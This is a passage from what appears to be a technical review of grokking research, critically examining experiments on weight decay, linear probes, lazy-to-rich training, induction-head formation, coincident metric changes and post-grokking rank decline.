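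In the first version of the paper, Sivasankar called agreement between units a causal precursor of grokking, based on an experiment that changed weight decay after the units had come to agree. Sivasankar withdrew this claim because the experiment never manipulated the agreement, so it couldn't show what the agreement caused. Sivasankar also withdrew the claim that the score was the earliest available predictor of circuit formation, because memorisation comes earlier and the score poorly predicts when grokking happens.

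Another kind of intervention blocks part of the network from learning. Salah and Yevick froze the vectors for the numbers, which suppressed grokking. This suggests that their network needs to learn these vectors to grok. But freezing them prevents every change in them, not just the stripes, so the result can't show that the stripes themselves matter.

Xu's interventions target the signal more directly. To raise the commutator defect, Xu either pushed the weights once along a direction associated with it or repeatedly added noise at right angles to the gradient. To lower it, Xu removed or penalised the part of the gradient outside the subspace in which the weights had moved during an ordinary run. On the bracket task, the push brought grokking forward from about step 2,900 to 1,500, and removing that part of the gradient delayed it to about 4,500. On the command task, the push prevented grokking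 within the training budget, while the noise led to grokking at about step 8,500. Xu calls this a 32% speed-up over the fastest ordinary run, but that run grokked at about step 9,500, so the speed-up is closer to 11%.

In modular arithmetic, raising the defect had no effect, but lowering it prevented grokking. Xu concludes that the updates outside the subspace are necessary for grokking. They may be, but removing them also blocks many directions in which the network could learn the rule, whatever happens to the defect. Removing an equally large part of the gradient at random would help separate these effects, but Xu's five conditions don't include this control.

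Truong and colleagues avoided the objection to changing weight decay by intervening on the activations instead. At every training step, before computing the loss, they replaced each example's activations with 90% of its own plus 10% of another example's. All ten networks still grokked, but at step 19,420 on average instead of 14,360. In a further experiment, they also rescaled the weights to match their size in ordinary runs. Of 30 networks, 28 grokked, on average about 8,300 steps later than the ordinary ones. The delay therefore doesn't seem to come from a change in the weights' overall size.

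It is less clear that the experiment manipulates spectral entropy. If the two examples in each mixture are unrelated, as they should be in a random batch, mixing multiplies the variance in every direction by 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82. Each direction keeps the same share of the variance, so the entropy doesn't change. Mixing can therefore affect the entropy only indirectly, by changing what the network learns. It also adds part of an example that usually has a different answer, which makes the training pairs harder to fit. This alone could slow learning, and the slower learning might then keep the entropy high.

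Truong and colleagues acknowledge that side effects on the gradients or optimiser could contribute to the delay, and they do not make a fully causal claim. Their results also conflict with their suggestion that entropy collapse is necessary for grokking. According to a figure caption, mixing kept the entropy at or above 0.609, yet all ten networks grokked. A stronger test would add a term to the loss that directly keeps the entropy high, and compare its effect with that of an equally disruptive term that does not affect the entropy.

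## Gradual representations and a late output layer

Golwala suggested that on harder tasks, a network's representation becomes orderly long before its output layer can use it. If so, steady progress inside the network could produce a late jump in test accuracy even without a threshold in the scoring rule. Researchers can test this by comparing the network's accuracy with that of a linear probe, a new output layer trained on the network's frozen activations.

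### Splitting the network in two

In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues write a network as

f(x) = W φ(x)

The encoder, φ, is everything up to the last hidden layer, and W is the output layer. The probe starts with random weights in place of W and is trained for 200 steps on the network's own training examples.

The choice of examples used to fit the probe matters. Suppose the right answer y is always +1 or −1, and the last hidden layer has two units. The rule unit equals 2y on every example. The memory unit equals 0.5y on training examples but is randomly +0.5 or −0.5 on unseen ones. If the output weights are 0.1 for the rule unit and 1 for the memory unit, the network's output on an unseen example is 0.2y plus or minus 0.5, so its sign is right only half the time. A least-squares probe fitted to the training examples weights the units in proportion to their sizes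 on those examples, 2 to 0.5. Its output on unseen examples is proportional to 4y plus or minus 0.25, which always has the right sign.

If we swap the sizes, so that the rule unit is 0.5y and the memory unit is plus or minus 2, the same kind of probe relies mainly on the memory unit and does no better than chance on unseen examples. A probe fitted to other unseen examples would still find the rule. A probe fitted only to training examples can therefore miss a weak rule, but if it succeeds on unseen examples, the rule is already prominent in the representation.

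Chou and colleagues train their probe with a weight decay of 1, which they say ensures that high accuracy reflects real structure and not memorisation. But at their learning rate of 0.001, this decay shrinks the probe's weights by only about 18% over 200 steps. Testing the probe on unseen examples is a better safeguard against memorisation.

### A probe that gets there first

*Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) reports a clear lead of this kind in networks with one hidden layer that learned addition modulo 31. Its probe is a ridge regression (a least-squares fit with a penalty on large weights) fitted only to the training pairs. It reached 90% accuracy on unseen pairs more than 3,000 updates before the network did. Over the period studied, the network got every training pair right and its training loss varied by less than 8%, while its accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to above 90%.

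The lead is measured fairly, since both events use the same 90% level and the researchers fixed the period before they drew the runs. By this measure, at least 3,000 updates of the delay arise in the output layer. One likely reason is that ridge regression finds its best weights in a single calculation, whereas the network's output layer moves in small steps and the training loss pushes it only weakly once it fits the training pairs. The result may not extend to larger networks. At moduli 47 and 61, networks with three or four hidden layers rarely met the paper's joint criterion, even over periods the researchers chose after seeing the runs.

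The probe's lead also doesn't show that the encoder improved gradually. Probe accuracy counts only the top-ranked answer, so it can jump for the same reasons as test accuracy.

### How easily a probe could succeed

Chou and colleagues looked for gradual improvement in six settings, training a plain feed-forward network and a transformer on each of three tasks: addition modulo 113, combining rearrangements of five objects, and sparse parity with 3 relevant positions out of 40. Their main evidence for these tasks comes from two measures other than probe accuracy.

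The first is the critical dimension. Projecting the activations for two answers onto a randomly chosen subspace discards some information. The critical dimension is roughly the smallest number of dimensions the subspace can have for a linear boundary to still separate the two groups at least half the time. A low value means many different output layers would work, including poorly chosen ones.

This is different from asking how well the best output layer would work. Consider two clouds of points in a plane, with centres 4 units apart and a standard deviation of 1 along the line that joins them. The best boundary classifies 97.7% of points correctly, however widely the clouds spread at right angles to that line. But if we keep only each point's position along a direction at 45 degrees to the line, accuracy falls from about 97.7% to 58% as the sideways standard deviation rises from 0.1 to 10.

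The critical dimension fell gradually in all six settings. Roughly 20–80% of the fall on training examples, and 5–50% on test examples, came before test accuracy began to rise. Chou and colleagues date the start of the rise to the first of at least three consecutive checkpoints at which smoothed test accuracy exceeds 5% of its eventual maximum. For parity, where guessing gives 50% accuracy, they use a threshold of 60%.

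These results are good evidence that the encoder keeps changing in a useful direction before the jump. But the test examples are the relevant ones for generalisation, and on those as little as a twentieth of the improvement came early. Some of that early progress also happened before the plateau, while the network was still fitting its training examples. The critical dimension can also fall without any improvement in the best possible accuracy, as in the example of the two clouds. The sparse-parity transformer adds little evidence, because it clearly grokked in only one of three seeds.

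The other measure is high when the encoder's activations are similar for examples with the same answer and dissimilar for examples with different answers. Chou and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, it is proportional to how fast a new output layer would learn at first. They call it NTK alignment, after the neural tangent kernel, which measures how similarly two examples' outputs respond to small changes in the weights.

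Before grokking, this alignment was much higher on training examples than on test examples. In the feed-forward network that combined rearrangements, the gap peaked at about when training accuracy reached its maximum and shrank towards zero as the network generalised. Chou and colleagues conclude that the output layer learns in a direction that favours the training data.

However, they calculate the alignment from the encoder's activations alone, without the output layer's weights. The gap therefore shows that the encoder has organised the training examples better than the test examples. An output layer trained on these activations would favour the training data, but partly because of how the encoder had organised them. Chou and colleagues also found a smaller gap in networks that didn't grok, but in five of the six settings those networks had more training data, which could shrink the gap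 by itself.

### From lazy to rich training

Chou and colleagues present their results as a correction to *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, in which Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues argue that a network first fits its training data with nearly fixed features and only later learns better ones. They call a network lazy while its output is almost a linear function of its weights:

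f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

Here w₀ denotes the initial weights, and the gradient ∇f(w₀, x) describes how the output would change if each weight changed slightly. These gradients are the features, and as long as the approximation holds, training only changes how the network combines them. In rich training, the features themselves change.

A parameter α multiplies the network's output and controls how lazy the network is. If α is 100 times larger, a weight change has 100 times the effect on the output, so the network can fit its training examples with much smaller weight changes, which leave its features almost unchanged. Kumar and colleagues expect grokking when the network starts out lazy, its initial features suit the task badly, and it has enough data to generalise eventually but not immediately.

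The main example is a network that learns y = ½(β · x)², where β is a fixed direction it must learn from the data. The network's initial features favour linear functions of x, but the target is purely quadratic. With D input values, a network with fixed features needs on the order of D² examples, or about 10,000 when D is 100, while a network that can change its features needs far fewer. Between these two amounts of data, the network can generalise only by learning new features. Test loss first rises as the network fits a linear function, then starts to fall after 1,000–2,000 epochs, when the hidden weights begin to line up with β.

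In this example, the output weights are fixed at 1. The network still groks, so grokking doesn't require a late output layer. It doesn't require weight decay either. Kumar and colleagues used none here or in a feed-forward network for modular addition, and the total size of the weights grew in both. This is hard to reconcile with Varma and colleagues' account, in which weight decay favours a general solution that needs smaller weights.

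Kumar and colleagues also changed the delay by changing α. In the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues used for modular addition, grokking vanished at α = 0.15. In another test, it vanished when they raised weight decay from 1 to 5 and returned when they raised α from 0.5 to 1.4. They suggest that weight decay pushes a network out of lazy training and that a larger α can offset this effect.

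The two accounts differ over whether the representation improves before test accuracy begins to rise. Chou and colleagues say that, on a strict reading of the lazy-to-rich account, the representation should hardly improve before then, and the critical dimension should stay near its initial value. They found that the critical dimension had already fallen by the time test accuracy began to rise.

This rules out fixed features in Chou and colleagues' networks, but Kumar and colleagues had already conceded much of the point. They report that their modular-addition transformer, trained with AdamW, quickly departed from the linear approximation and still grokked, so they call the transition from lazy to rich training "sufficient but not necessary" for delayed generalisation. Five of Chou and colleagues' six settings also use AdamW. The comparison is also hard to interpret because Chou and colleagues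 say in one appendix that a large output scale makes networks rich and in another that it makes them lazy.

The lazy-to-rich account also does not require the later change to be sudden. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) analyses training as a fast phase that approaches the lazy solution, followed by a slower phase that approaches the rich one. Both sides agree that useful features arrive late because the network learns them slowly, but they disagree about whether this learning has a distinct start.

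### Grokking on handwritten digits

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark produced grokking on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, by starting with unusually large weights and using 1,000 of the 60,000 training images. Chou and colleagues repeated this with initial weights six times their normal size. Before the jump in test accuracy, the probe became less accurate and the critical dimension rose, so the representation was worsening. The gap between training and test accuracy was also much larger for the network than for the probe, which suggests that the output layer was overfitting.

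The delay and these warning signs both disappeared with normal initial weights and 10,000 images. Chou and colleagues conclude that the delayed improvement came from the training setup, and call the case spurious. Because they changed the weights and the amount of data together, they can't say how much each contributed. They also note that the network ended at about 80% accuracy, compared with nearly 98% for a support vector machine, a standard classifier. That comparison may be unfair, since 98% is typical of support vector machines trained on all 60,000 images.

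Kumar and colleagues also eliminated grokking on MNIST, but by reducing α without changing the initial weights. They interpret it as another example of lazy training, because large initial weights have much the same effect as a large α. Both explanations attribute grokking here to the large weights, but lazy training, in which features stay nearly fixed, doesn't explain why the representation got worse. An onset rule based on any large change in the critical dimension would have given a lead here, even though the metric was moving in the wrong direction.

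### Attention during a loss plateau

Parts of a network other than the output layer can also hold back the rest. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained small transformers on tasks with a fresh batch of examples at every step, which ruled out memorisation. In their main task, the network receives 16 numbers between 1 and 16. It must copy the first number, then give the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. For an input that begins 5, 14, 9, the correct output begins 5, 2, 6.

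The network has a single attention layer, whose weights determine how much each earlier position contributes to the current one. To produce a sum, it should attend to the two numbers being added. Gopalani and Hu's progress measure is the share of absolute attention weight that falls on the right positions. It rose from near 0 to about 0.8 over training, including a noticeable rise between steps 50 and 150, when the loss barely moved.

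The task helps explain why partly correct attention has so little effect. A network that finds only one of the two numbers can rule out just one of the 17 possible sums, because the other number can be anything from 1 to 16. The loss can't fall much until the network combines both numbers.

During the plateau, the network learned to copy the first number but handled the sums badly. Within about 50 steps, around 80% of neighbouring outputs were identical. The hidden states at different output positions also became almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. Neither pattern was present at the start of training, and both faded as attention improved. The hidden states became parallel after the attention layer but not before it, which suggests that attention was involved.

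Gopalani and Hu then intervened on attention directly. In some runs, they multiplied the attention on the correct positions by a constant. In others, they fixed some parts of the network at their values from a finished run and trained the rest from scratch.

| Change to training | Loss plateau | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| None | Long | Similarity peaks at about 0.95 |
| Right attention × 10 from the start | Shorter | Similarity peaks at about 0.6, briefly |
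| Right attention × 0.5 or × 0.2 from the start | Much longer | Nearly parallel for longer |
| Final embeddings, with final query and key weights | None of note | Similarity reaches about 0.45 |
| Final embeddings, with all final attention weights | None of note | Similarity reaches about 0.15 |
| Final embeddings and output layer | Still long | Still nearly parallel |

The query and key weights determine where the network attends. Supplying them removed the plateau, so the later layers can learn quickly once attention is right. Supplying a finished output layer along with the embeddings didn't help, nor did supplying the finished layers between attention and output. In this task, most of the delay therefore comes from slow learning of attention, not from the output layer.

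The multiplication experiments are weaker evidence on their own. Gopalani and Hu used linear attention, whose weights don't have to add up to one, so multiplying some of them by ten also makes the attention layer's output larger. Applying the same factor to an equal number of wrong positions would have helped separate the effect of where the network attends from the effect of scale. The runs with fixed attention weights don't have this problem.

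### Could the network have used what the probe found?

A probe's success may reflect the probe more than the network. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026) trained transformers to predict the next number in a Collatz sequence, which halves even numbers and replaces an odd number n with 3n + 1. A linear probe could recover certain remainders of the input number from the trained encoder. But it did equally well on an encoder with random weights, so its success was not evidence that the trained network had learned to compute those remainders.

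Any probe result therefore needs a comparison with an untrained encoder. The problem is probably less serious for modular addition, because the probe has to predict the answer for unseen pairs rather than recover a property of the input. If a linear layer on random features could do that, the network should be able to generalise early without learning new features.

A probe on the last hidden layer also has an advantage over probes on earlier layers, because it shows that the network could use what the probe found. The network's output layer is linear, so it could have the same weights as the probe, which would give the network the same accuracy. The probe doesn't show whether training would lead the network to use what the probe found.

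A network can fail to use a component that it later depends on, as an experiment on a different task shows. In *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024) trained a transformer to fill in missing entries in 7 × 7 matrices with a simple underlying structure. Until its loss dropped suddenly at around step 15,000, the network copied the visible entries and predicted roughly zero for the missing ones. When they put the finished network's attention weights into the network from step 4,000, the error on missing entries stayed almost the same, at 0.2246 compared with 0.2236. In the finished network, making attention uniform raised this error from 0.0128 to 0.2183.

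The early network didn't benefit from the finished attention weights because its other layers had not learned to work with them. Gopalani and Hu's transformers did benefit, but their other layers trained after the change. Swapping in a component without further training tests whether the current network can use it. Testing whether the lack of that component was slowing learning requires training after the swap.

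Interventions of the second kind suggest that both the encoder and the decoder affect when a grokking network generalises. *Let Me Grok for You* (2025) reports that copying the embedding from a smaller, weaker model into a new network sped up generalisation and made its progress continuous. *Beyond Embedding Transfer* (2026) reports that transplanting internal blocks in modular addition brought the start of generalisation forward by about 617 steps. *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022) treats everything after the embedding as a decoder. Applying weight decay to the decoder alone made the network generalise much earlier, and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, had a similar effect. These results fit a race between feature learning and memorisation, in which the network generalises sooner if it gets good features earlier or if memorising is harder for its later layers.

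None of these experiments uses the probe itself, and *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* never installs its probe in the network. A more direct test would replace the output layer with the probe partway through the plateau and then continue training. If test accuracy jumped at once and stayed high, the old output layer had been limiting it. A jump followed by a fall would mean that training still favoured the memorised answers. Researchers could also remove the directions the probe relies on from the finished network's activations, as Nanda and colleagues did with the directions that carry the key frequencies. A large loss of accuracy would show that the network had come to depend on the structure the probe found early.

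## Metrics that change together

When an internal metric and a behavioural metric change at the same time, researchers often take the tie as evidence of reorganisation, especially if several other metrics move too. The argument has four steps:

1. Several continuous metrics change sharply within the same short part of training.
2. The metrics are independent measurements of the network.
3. If each metric were a thresholded readout of something gradual, they would rarely all cross their thresholds at once.
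4. So a single fast change in the network moved them all.

The chance that several metrics change at about the same time by coincidence depends on whether they are independent. Suppose a run lasts 10,000 steps and four metrics each change at a random step. The chance that all four changes fall within 500 steps of one another is about 1 in 2,000. But if three of the metrics always change together, only two separate changes have to fall within 500 steps of each other, and the chance rises to about 1 in 10.

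### Induction heads

In the best-known case, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training at the AI company Anthropic (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022). The largest had 13 billion parameters.

An induction head is an attention head that continues patterns from earlier in a text. If token B followed token A before, the head makes B more likely the next time A appears. This normally takes two heads in different layers. The earlier head copies information about each token into the vector of the token after it. When A appears again, the later head attends to the token whose predecessor was A, which is B, and raises B's logit. The method works even on random tokens, so it doesn't rely on a stored table of common word pairs.

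Olsson and colleagues found that four measures changed between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens:

- In-context learning improved. They measured it as how much lower the loss is on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. The difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4, which means a typical probability on the right token about 1.5 times as high.
- Some heads began to score highly on prefix matching, the share of attention that goes to the token an induction head should pick.
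- The training loss fell faster for a while, which left a visible bump in its curve.
- The models' predictions began to change in a different direction. The researchers plotted this by reducing the losses on 10,000 tokens to their two main directions of variation.

One-layer models, which can't form the two-layer mechanism, showed none of these changes. Individual predictions also changed as expected. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, a model became better at completing "Dursleys" when the name had already appeared in the text, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

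The timing of the changes can be compared more precisely in the small models. Their window ran from about 1 to 3 billion tokens, and the researchers saved a snapshot every 50 million tokens, so about 40 of each model's 200 snapshots fall inside it. For the large models, they saved only about 15 snapshots per run, at doubling intervals. In models of up to 16 layers, the snapshots nearest the window are at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one falls inside it. Two changes a billion tokens apart could both first appear at that snapshot. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the coincidence weaker evidence in large models.

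### Why independence is hard to obtain

Three of the four measures are calculated from the model's losses on individual tokens, so a sudden improvement in predicting repeated text will more or less automatically change all three. Only prefix matching uses different data, the attention weights. The four measures changing together is therefore evidence of only one coincidence in timing, between attention and losses.

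The models also provide less evidence than their number suggests. Olsson and colleagues trained each model once, and models trained on the same dataset saw the same examples in the same order. An unusual stretch of text could therefore have affected many models at the same point, though it probably didn't, because small models trained only on books went through the same change.

Continuous metrics can also change together when they depend on the scale of the logits. Suppose a network gives the right answer a logit of 1 and each of 112 wrong answers a logit of 0. If all the logits become ten times larger, perhaps because a final normalisation layer amplifies them more, the loss falls from 3.74 to 0.005 and the Brier score from 0.96 to nearly 0. Restricted and excluded loss can change too, because filtering is linear and the filtered logits grow by the same factor. Accuracy stays at 100% because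 the network ranks the answers exactly as before.

Internal metrics may overlap just as much. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence*, trained a 48-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 97. They report that the Gini coefficient and the inverse participation ratio of its embedding's frequency strengths rose together as it began to generalise. The inverse participation ratio is the sum of the fourth powers of the strengths divided by the square of the sum of their squares. With four equal strengths, the Gini coefficient is 0 and the ratio is 0.25. If all the strength moves to one frequency, they rise to 0.75 and 1. Both measure concentration in the same spectrum, so observing both rise adds little to observing just one.

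Zhang and colleagues conclude that the network's organisation changes discontinuously. But much of their structural analysis compares checkpoints at steps 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, so a gradual change between 1,000 and 10,000 would also look discontinuous. They also say that the internal structure was already changing while training and test accuracy stayed constant.

Changes to training settings are another common cause. The learning rate scales the updates to every weight, so changing it can move many metrics at once. Changing weight decay can do the same. When Olsson and colleagues lowered weight decay at step 4,750, the loss curves of all the small models deviated slightly at that step.

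According to the paper, no scheduled change coincides with the transition. But in the small models, the learning rate was still rising over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the start of the window. This warm-up may have influenced the timing, but it can't have caused the transition by itself, because the one-layer models had the same warm-up and no transition.

An optimiser instability could have a similar effect, because one oversized update can disturb weights throughout the network and make many metrics jump and recover together. One of Olsson and colleagues' six-layer models had a loss spike that they couldn't explain. Recording the learning rate and gradient size alongside the other metrics would help identify such cases.

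### Moving the transition

Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture to see whether the transition would move. An attention head decides where to attend by comparing a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token. In a one-layer model, B's key contains no information about the A before it, so the head can't find B by looking for A. The researchers therefore mixed each key with the previous one:

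new key at position j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)

Each head learns its own value of s between 0 and 1. This change lets a single layer perform induction. With it, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than unmodified models trained the same way.

This is better evidence than the coincidence, because the training schedule and data were the same and only the architecture differed. It shows that access to the previous token affects when in-context learning appears, but mechanisms other than induction heads might also use that access. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the transition could be the point at which a model learns to make its layers work together, which would make induction heads and other mechanisms possible at the same time. Induction heads would then be one result of that change and might account for only part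 of the improvement.

Ablation helps to separate these possibilities in small models. When Olsson and colleagues removed the induction heads from attention-only models, almost all in-context learning disappeared. Barez and colleagues point out that removing a head from a finished model shows only that the model depends on it at that checkpoint, not that the head's formation caused the ability to develop. Olsson and colleagues partly address this by ablating heads throughout training, and they find that in-context learning begins to depend on the heads at the start of the transition. They did not run these ablations on the full-scale models.

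### A common fast change without a new mechanism

Even independent metrics with separate thresholds will change together if the quantity they depend on accelerates. In the simplified parity network that Barak and colleagues solved, the relevant weight reaches 20, 50 and 100 after 95%, 98% and 99% of the run, respectively. Three metrics with thresholds at those levels would all change within the last 5% of training, despite a fivefold difference between the lowest and highest thresholds. The weight is growing quickly by then, but it follows the same equation throughout the run.

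Induction heads may form in a similar way. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, start from a toy model in which several parts must work together. In a version with three numbers, a, b and c, the product has to reach 1 and the loss is

½(1 − abc)²

Gradient descent makes a grow at the rate bc(1 − abc), so a learns slowly while b and c are small, and likewise for the other two. If all three start at 0.1, they develop as follows:

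| Time | Each number | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.8% |
| 8 | 0.47 | 11% |
| 9 | 0.75 | 42% |
| 10 | 0.97 | 91% |

If b and c are 1 from the start, the product begins at 10% and reaches 90% after 2.2 units of time, with no plateau. When all three learn together, the same rise takes about 2.0 units but starts only after nearly 8. The interaction hardly changes the length of the rise, so the jump looks sudden mainly because of the long wait before it.

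Separate metrics for a, b and c would also rise together, since each of these numbers changes faster during training as the others grow. So metrics for different parts of a network may not be independent.

Singh and colleagues tested this idea on a two-layer, attention-only transformer. The model received two labelled images and had to label a third image from the same class as one of them. At first it chose between the two labels at random, with 50% accuracy. After a sharp drop in the loss, its accuracy was 99.99%.

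Singh and colleagues then supplied some of the circuit's computations in ideal form from the start of training and let the network learn the rest. The transition lasted about 200,000 iterations in the ordinary circuit and about 75,000 when they supplied the first layer's computation. When the network only had to learn to copy the chosen label to its output, the loss fell smoothly. They conclude that the transition comes from three interacting parts: the first layer, the matching of the images and the copying of the label. The network learns each part fairly smoothly when the other two are already in place.

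More image classes in the data slowed matching but not copying, and more labels slowed copying but not matching. Each change delayed the overall transition, so the loss curve alone wouldn't have shown whether matching or copying was responsible.

What looks like one event may also happen in stages. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified two-layer transformer. They proved that under idealised training, with all weights starting at zero, 19 numbers are enough to describe all its weights. Only three of these mattered at the end of training. One makes each label attend to the item before it, another makes the query attend to the right label, and the third sends that label to the output. When the researchers let only these three change, the induction head emerged slightly faster. They also proved that the three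 always emerge in a fixed sequence in this reduced model, although the drop in loss coincides with the formation of the head as a whole.

More frequent checkpoints can show which metric changes first in ordinary language models too. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes a 14-million-parameter model with a checkpoint every 100 steps. The paper measures influence by how strongly the losses on different tokens vary together when the weights vary. The induction score of the relevant heads began to rise just before the influence between repeated pieces of text increased. A figure caption describes the two as rising together, so any lead is small.

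Other changes that seem to belong to one transition happen much further apart in training. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) compares induction heads with attention sinks, which are heads that attend strongly to the first token whatever the text contains. In OLMo 1B, the induction heads had formed by 23 billion tokens, but sinks made up more than half of all heads only by 264 billion. The share of sinks rose from 7% to 70% between two neighbouring checkpoints. Xu calls this a sharp transition, but the checkpoints are 147 billion tokens apart, so the rise could have been fairly gradual.

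The number of transitions may also depend on the task. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, transformers had to infer a task from examples instead of copying. They learned to do this in several phases, with a different circuit in each.

### Loops and dimension during grokking

Tang and colleagues similarly claim that internal and behavioural metrics change together in grokking. They trained two-layer transformers on addition modulo 113, 149 and 197 and measured the shape of the embedding with persistent homology. This method treats the vector for each number as a point and joins points that lie within a given distance. As that distance increases, the joined points may form a loop, which later fills in. The loop's persistence is the difference between the distances at which it appears and fills in. For the corners of a square with sides of length 1, a loop appears at 1 and fills in at 1.41, the length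 of the diagonal, so its persistence is 0.41.

At modulus 197, the highest persistence stayed near 0.08 during memorisation and rose to between 0.20 and 0.25 with generalisation. Local intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many directions the points around a given point vary in, fell from about 20–25 to about 5. Tang and colleagues describe the two changes as simultaneous. (Other researchers have made a similar claim about low-rank weights and the drop in validation loss, according to Truong.)

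Loop persistence and local dimension are more independent than the Gini coefficient and the inverse participation ratio, because they describe different parts of the network. Loop persistence is measured on the embedding, and local dimension on the second layer's activations. But the network computes those activations from the embedding, so a change in the embedding can change both metrics. The published curves also average over several seeds. If the runs grok at different steps, averaging spreads out each transition and can hide a short lead or lag.

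A control experiment makes a purely external cause unlikely. Tang and colleagues shuffled some of the training labels and otherwise trained the transformers as before. With up to 10% shuffled, the networks still grokked and loop persistence rose with test accuracy. With 20% or more, they didn't generalise within 60,000 steps, and the correlation between persistence and accuracy largely disappeared. In the embedding, the correlation fell from 0.77 with no shuffling to 0.08 with 20% shuffled. The learning-rate schedule was the same in both cases, so it can't have produced the rise in persistence by itself.

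Tang and colleagues' own timing analysis complicates the claim that the changes are simultaneous. In the transformers, cross-correlation puts test accuracy about 1,000 steps ahead of the topological metrics, as Truong notes. The plots that support this lag show the total persistence of connected components, which measures how far apart the points are before they join into one group. They don't show loop persistence, but Tang and colleagues say that the lag holds for their topological metrics more generally.

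The researchers interpret the lag as a sign that the network first finds a correct way to answer and then reorganises its representation. A single gradual process could also produce the lag if accuracy rises fastest early on and the distances between points change fastest later. The same analysis gave a lag of nearly zero in plain feed-forward networks trained on the same task, so the relationship between accuracy and these distances depends on the architecture as well as the task.

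### Restricted accuracy and restricted loss

Tang and colleagues also applied the filters used to compute restricted and excluded loss, but measured accuracy instead of loss. In one run at modulus 197, both filtered accuracies closely tracked ordinary test accuracy. In Nanda and colleagues' main run, by contrast, restricted loss began to fall before the jump.

The choice of score can explain such a difference. As in Zhao's example, the probability of the right answer can rise a lot while a wrong answer remains slightly more probable. Restricted loss then falls, but restricted accuracy doesn't change until the right answer becomes the most probable one. Restricted accuracy could therefore change at the same time as test accuracy even if restricted loss had been falling for thousands of steps.

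Scoring by accuracy can also lengthen the lead. In the earlier toy model of addition modulo 113, memorisation adds noise with a standard deviation of 4, which filtering might reduce to about 0.16. A margin of 1 would then give the right answer the highest logit almost every time, although restricted loss would have fallen only from 4.73 to about 3.74. Restricted accuracy would therefore lead by more than restricted loss.

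The tie in Tang and colleagues' run has at least two possible explanations. The filtered logits may have contained enough interference to keep the correct answer from scoring highest, or the rule may have formed close to the jump. Nanda and colleagues used a one-layer transformer, a modulus of 113 and every training pair at each step. Tang and colleagues used two layers, layer normalisation and batches of 512, so the rule could well have developed differently. Their description also doesn't make clear whether excluded accuracy rose or fell as test accuracy rose. A rise would suggest that the network could answer correctly without the frequencies they removed, which would make the filter a poor measure of the rule. Computing restricted loss and restricted accuracy from the same filtered logits would show whether the choice of score had hidden a lead in this run.

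## Internal changes that follow the jump

Some internal metrics keep changing long after a network starts answering unseen examples correctly. In Tang and colleagues' transformers, the topological metrics trailed test accuracy by about 1,000 steps, and other researchers report lags more than ten times as long.

An internal metric can lag behind the jump because of consolidation, in which the new mechanism already determines the network's answers and further training makes it stronger or simpler. It can also lag because weight decay is still removing unused structure, shrinking any weight that the training loss doesn't keep large. Or the metric itself may respond late. In the ten-token example, the twenty-part metric reached its halfway point about 330 steps after exact match did, even though a single variable drove both.

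Ablation could help separate these cases. Suppose some directions in a weight matrix disappear in the 20,000 steps after the jump. A researcher could delete them from the checkpoint at the jump. If performance stays the same, the network had already stopped using them. If the test loss improves, they were interfering, perhaps as remnants of memorisation. If accuracy falls, the network still relied on them at the jump and stopped relying on them later.

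### Starting late and finishing late

An internal change that finishes after the jump may have caused it, but only if the change began before the jump. In the toy model of modular addition, with the circuit's margin fixed at 10, test accuracy is 48% when the memorised noise has a standard deviation of 4, and 99% when it has a standard deviation of 2. Suppose the noise starts at 4 and halves every 1,000 steps. Accuracy reaches 99% at step 1,000, but the noise doesn't complete 90% of its fall until about step 3,320. If the fall in noise is dated by this 90% point, it lags the jump by about 2,320 steps, even though it is the jump's only cause.

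Showing that an internal change begins after the jump is also difficult, because the internal metric may have its own threshold and stay flat while the quantity it measures is already changing.

### Effective rank after grokking

The most detailed study of a lag is *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, in which Truong tracks the effective rank of the embedding. A matrix stretches its inputs by different amounts along different perpendicular directions, and these amounts are its singular values, σ. If p_i is σ_i² divided by the sum of all the squared singular values, then

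effective rank = exp(−(p_1 ln p_1 + … + p_n ln p_n))

A matrix with four equal singular values has an effective rank of 4. If the values are 3, 3, 1 and 1, their squares make up 45%, 45%, 5% and 5% of the total, and the effective rank is 2.8. If the two weak values shrink to 0.1, the effective rank drops to 2.02, although the ordinary rank is still 4 because none of the values is zero.

In the main experiments, Truong trained feed-forward networks on addition and multiplication modulo 59 for 200,000 steps, with six seeds per setting. The total size of the weights stayed fixed at between 1 and 1.4 times the size that an ordinary run reaches at grokking. After test accuracy reached 90%, the rank took a median of 18,000 more steps for addition and 17,000 for multiplication to complete 90% of its remaining fall, which is about as long as the networks took to grok. No reasonable change to the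 settings brought this lag below 10,000 steps.

In these networks, rank at the jump was 3–5 times its final value. In the settings that grokked fastest, it fell from about 50 to about 7. In one-layer transformers, rank at the jump was only 1.3–1.5 times its final value, though the median lag was still about 27,000 steps. The transformer results are less reliable because each setting had only three seeds and 5 of the 21 runs with a fixed weight size never reached 90% accuracy.

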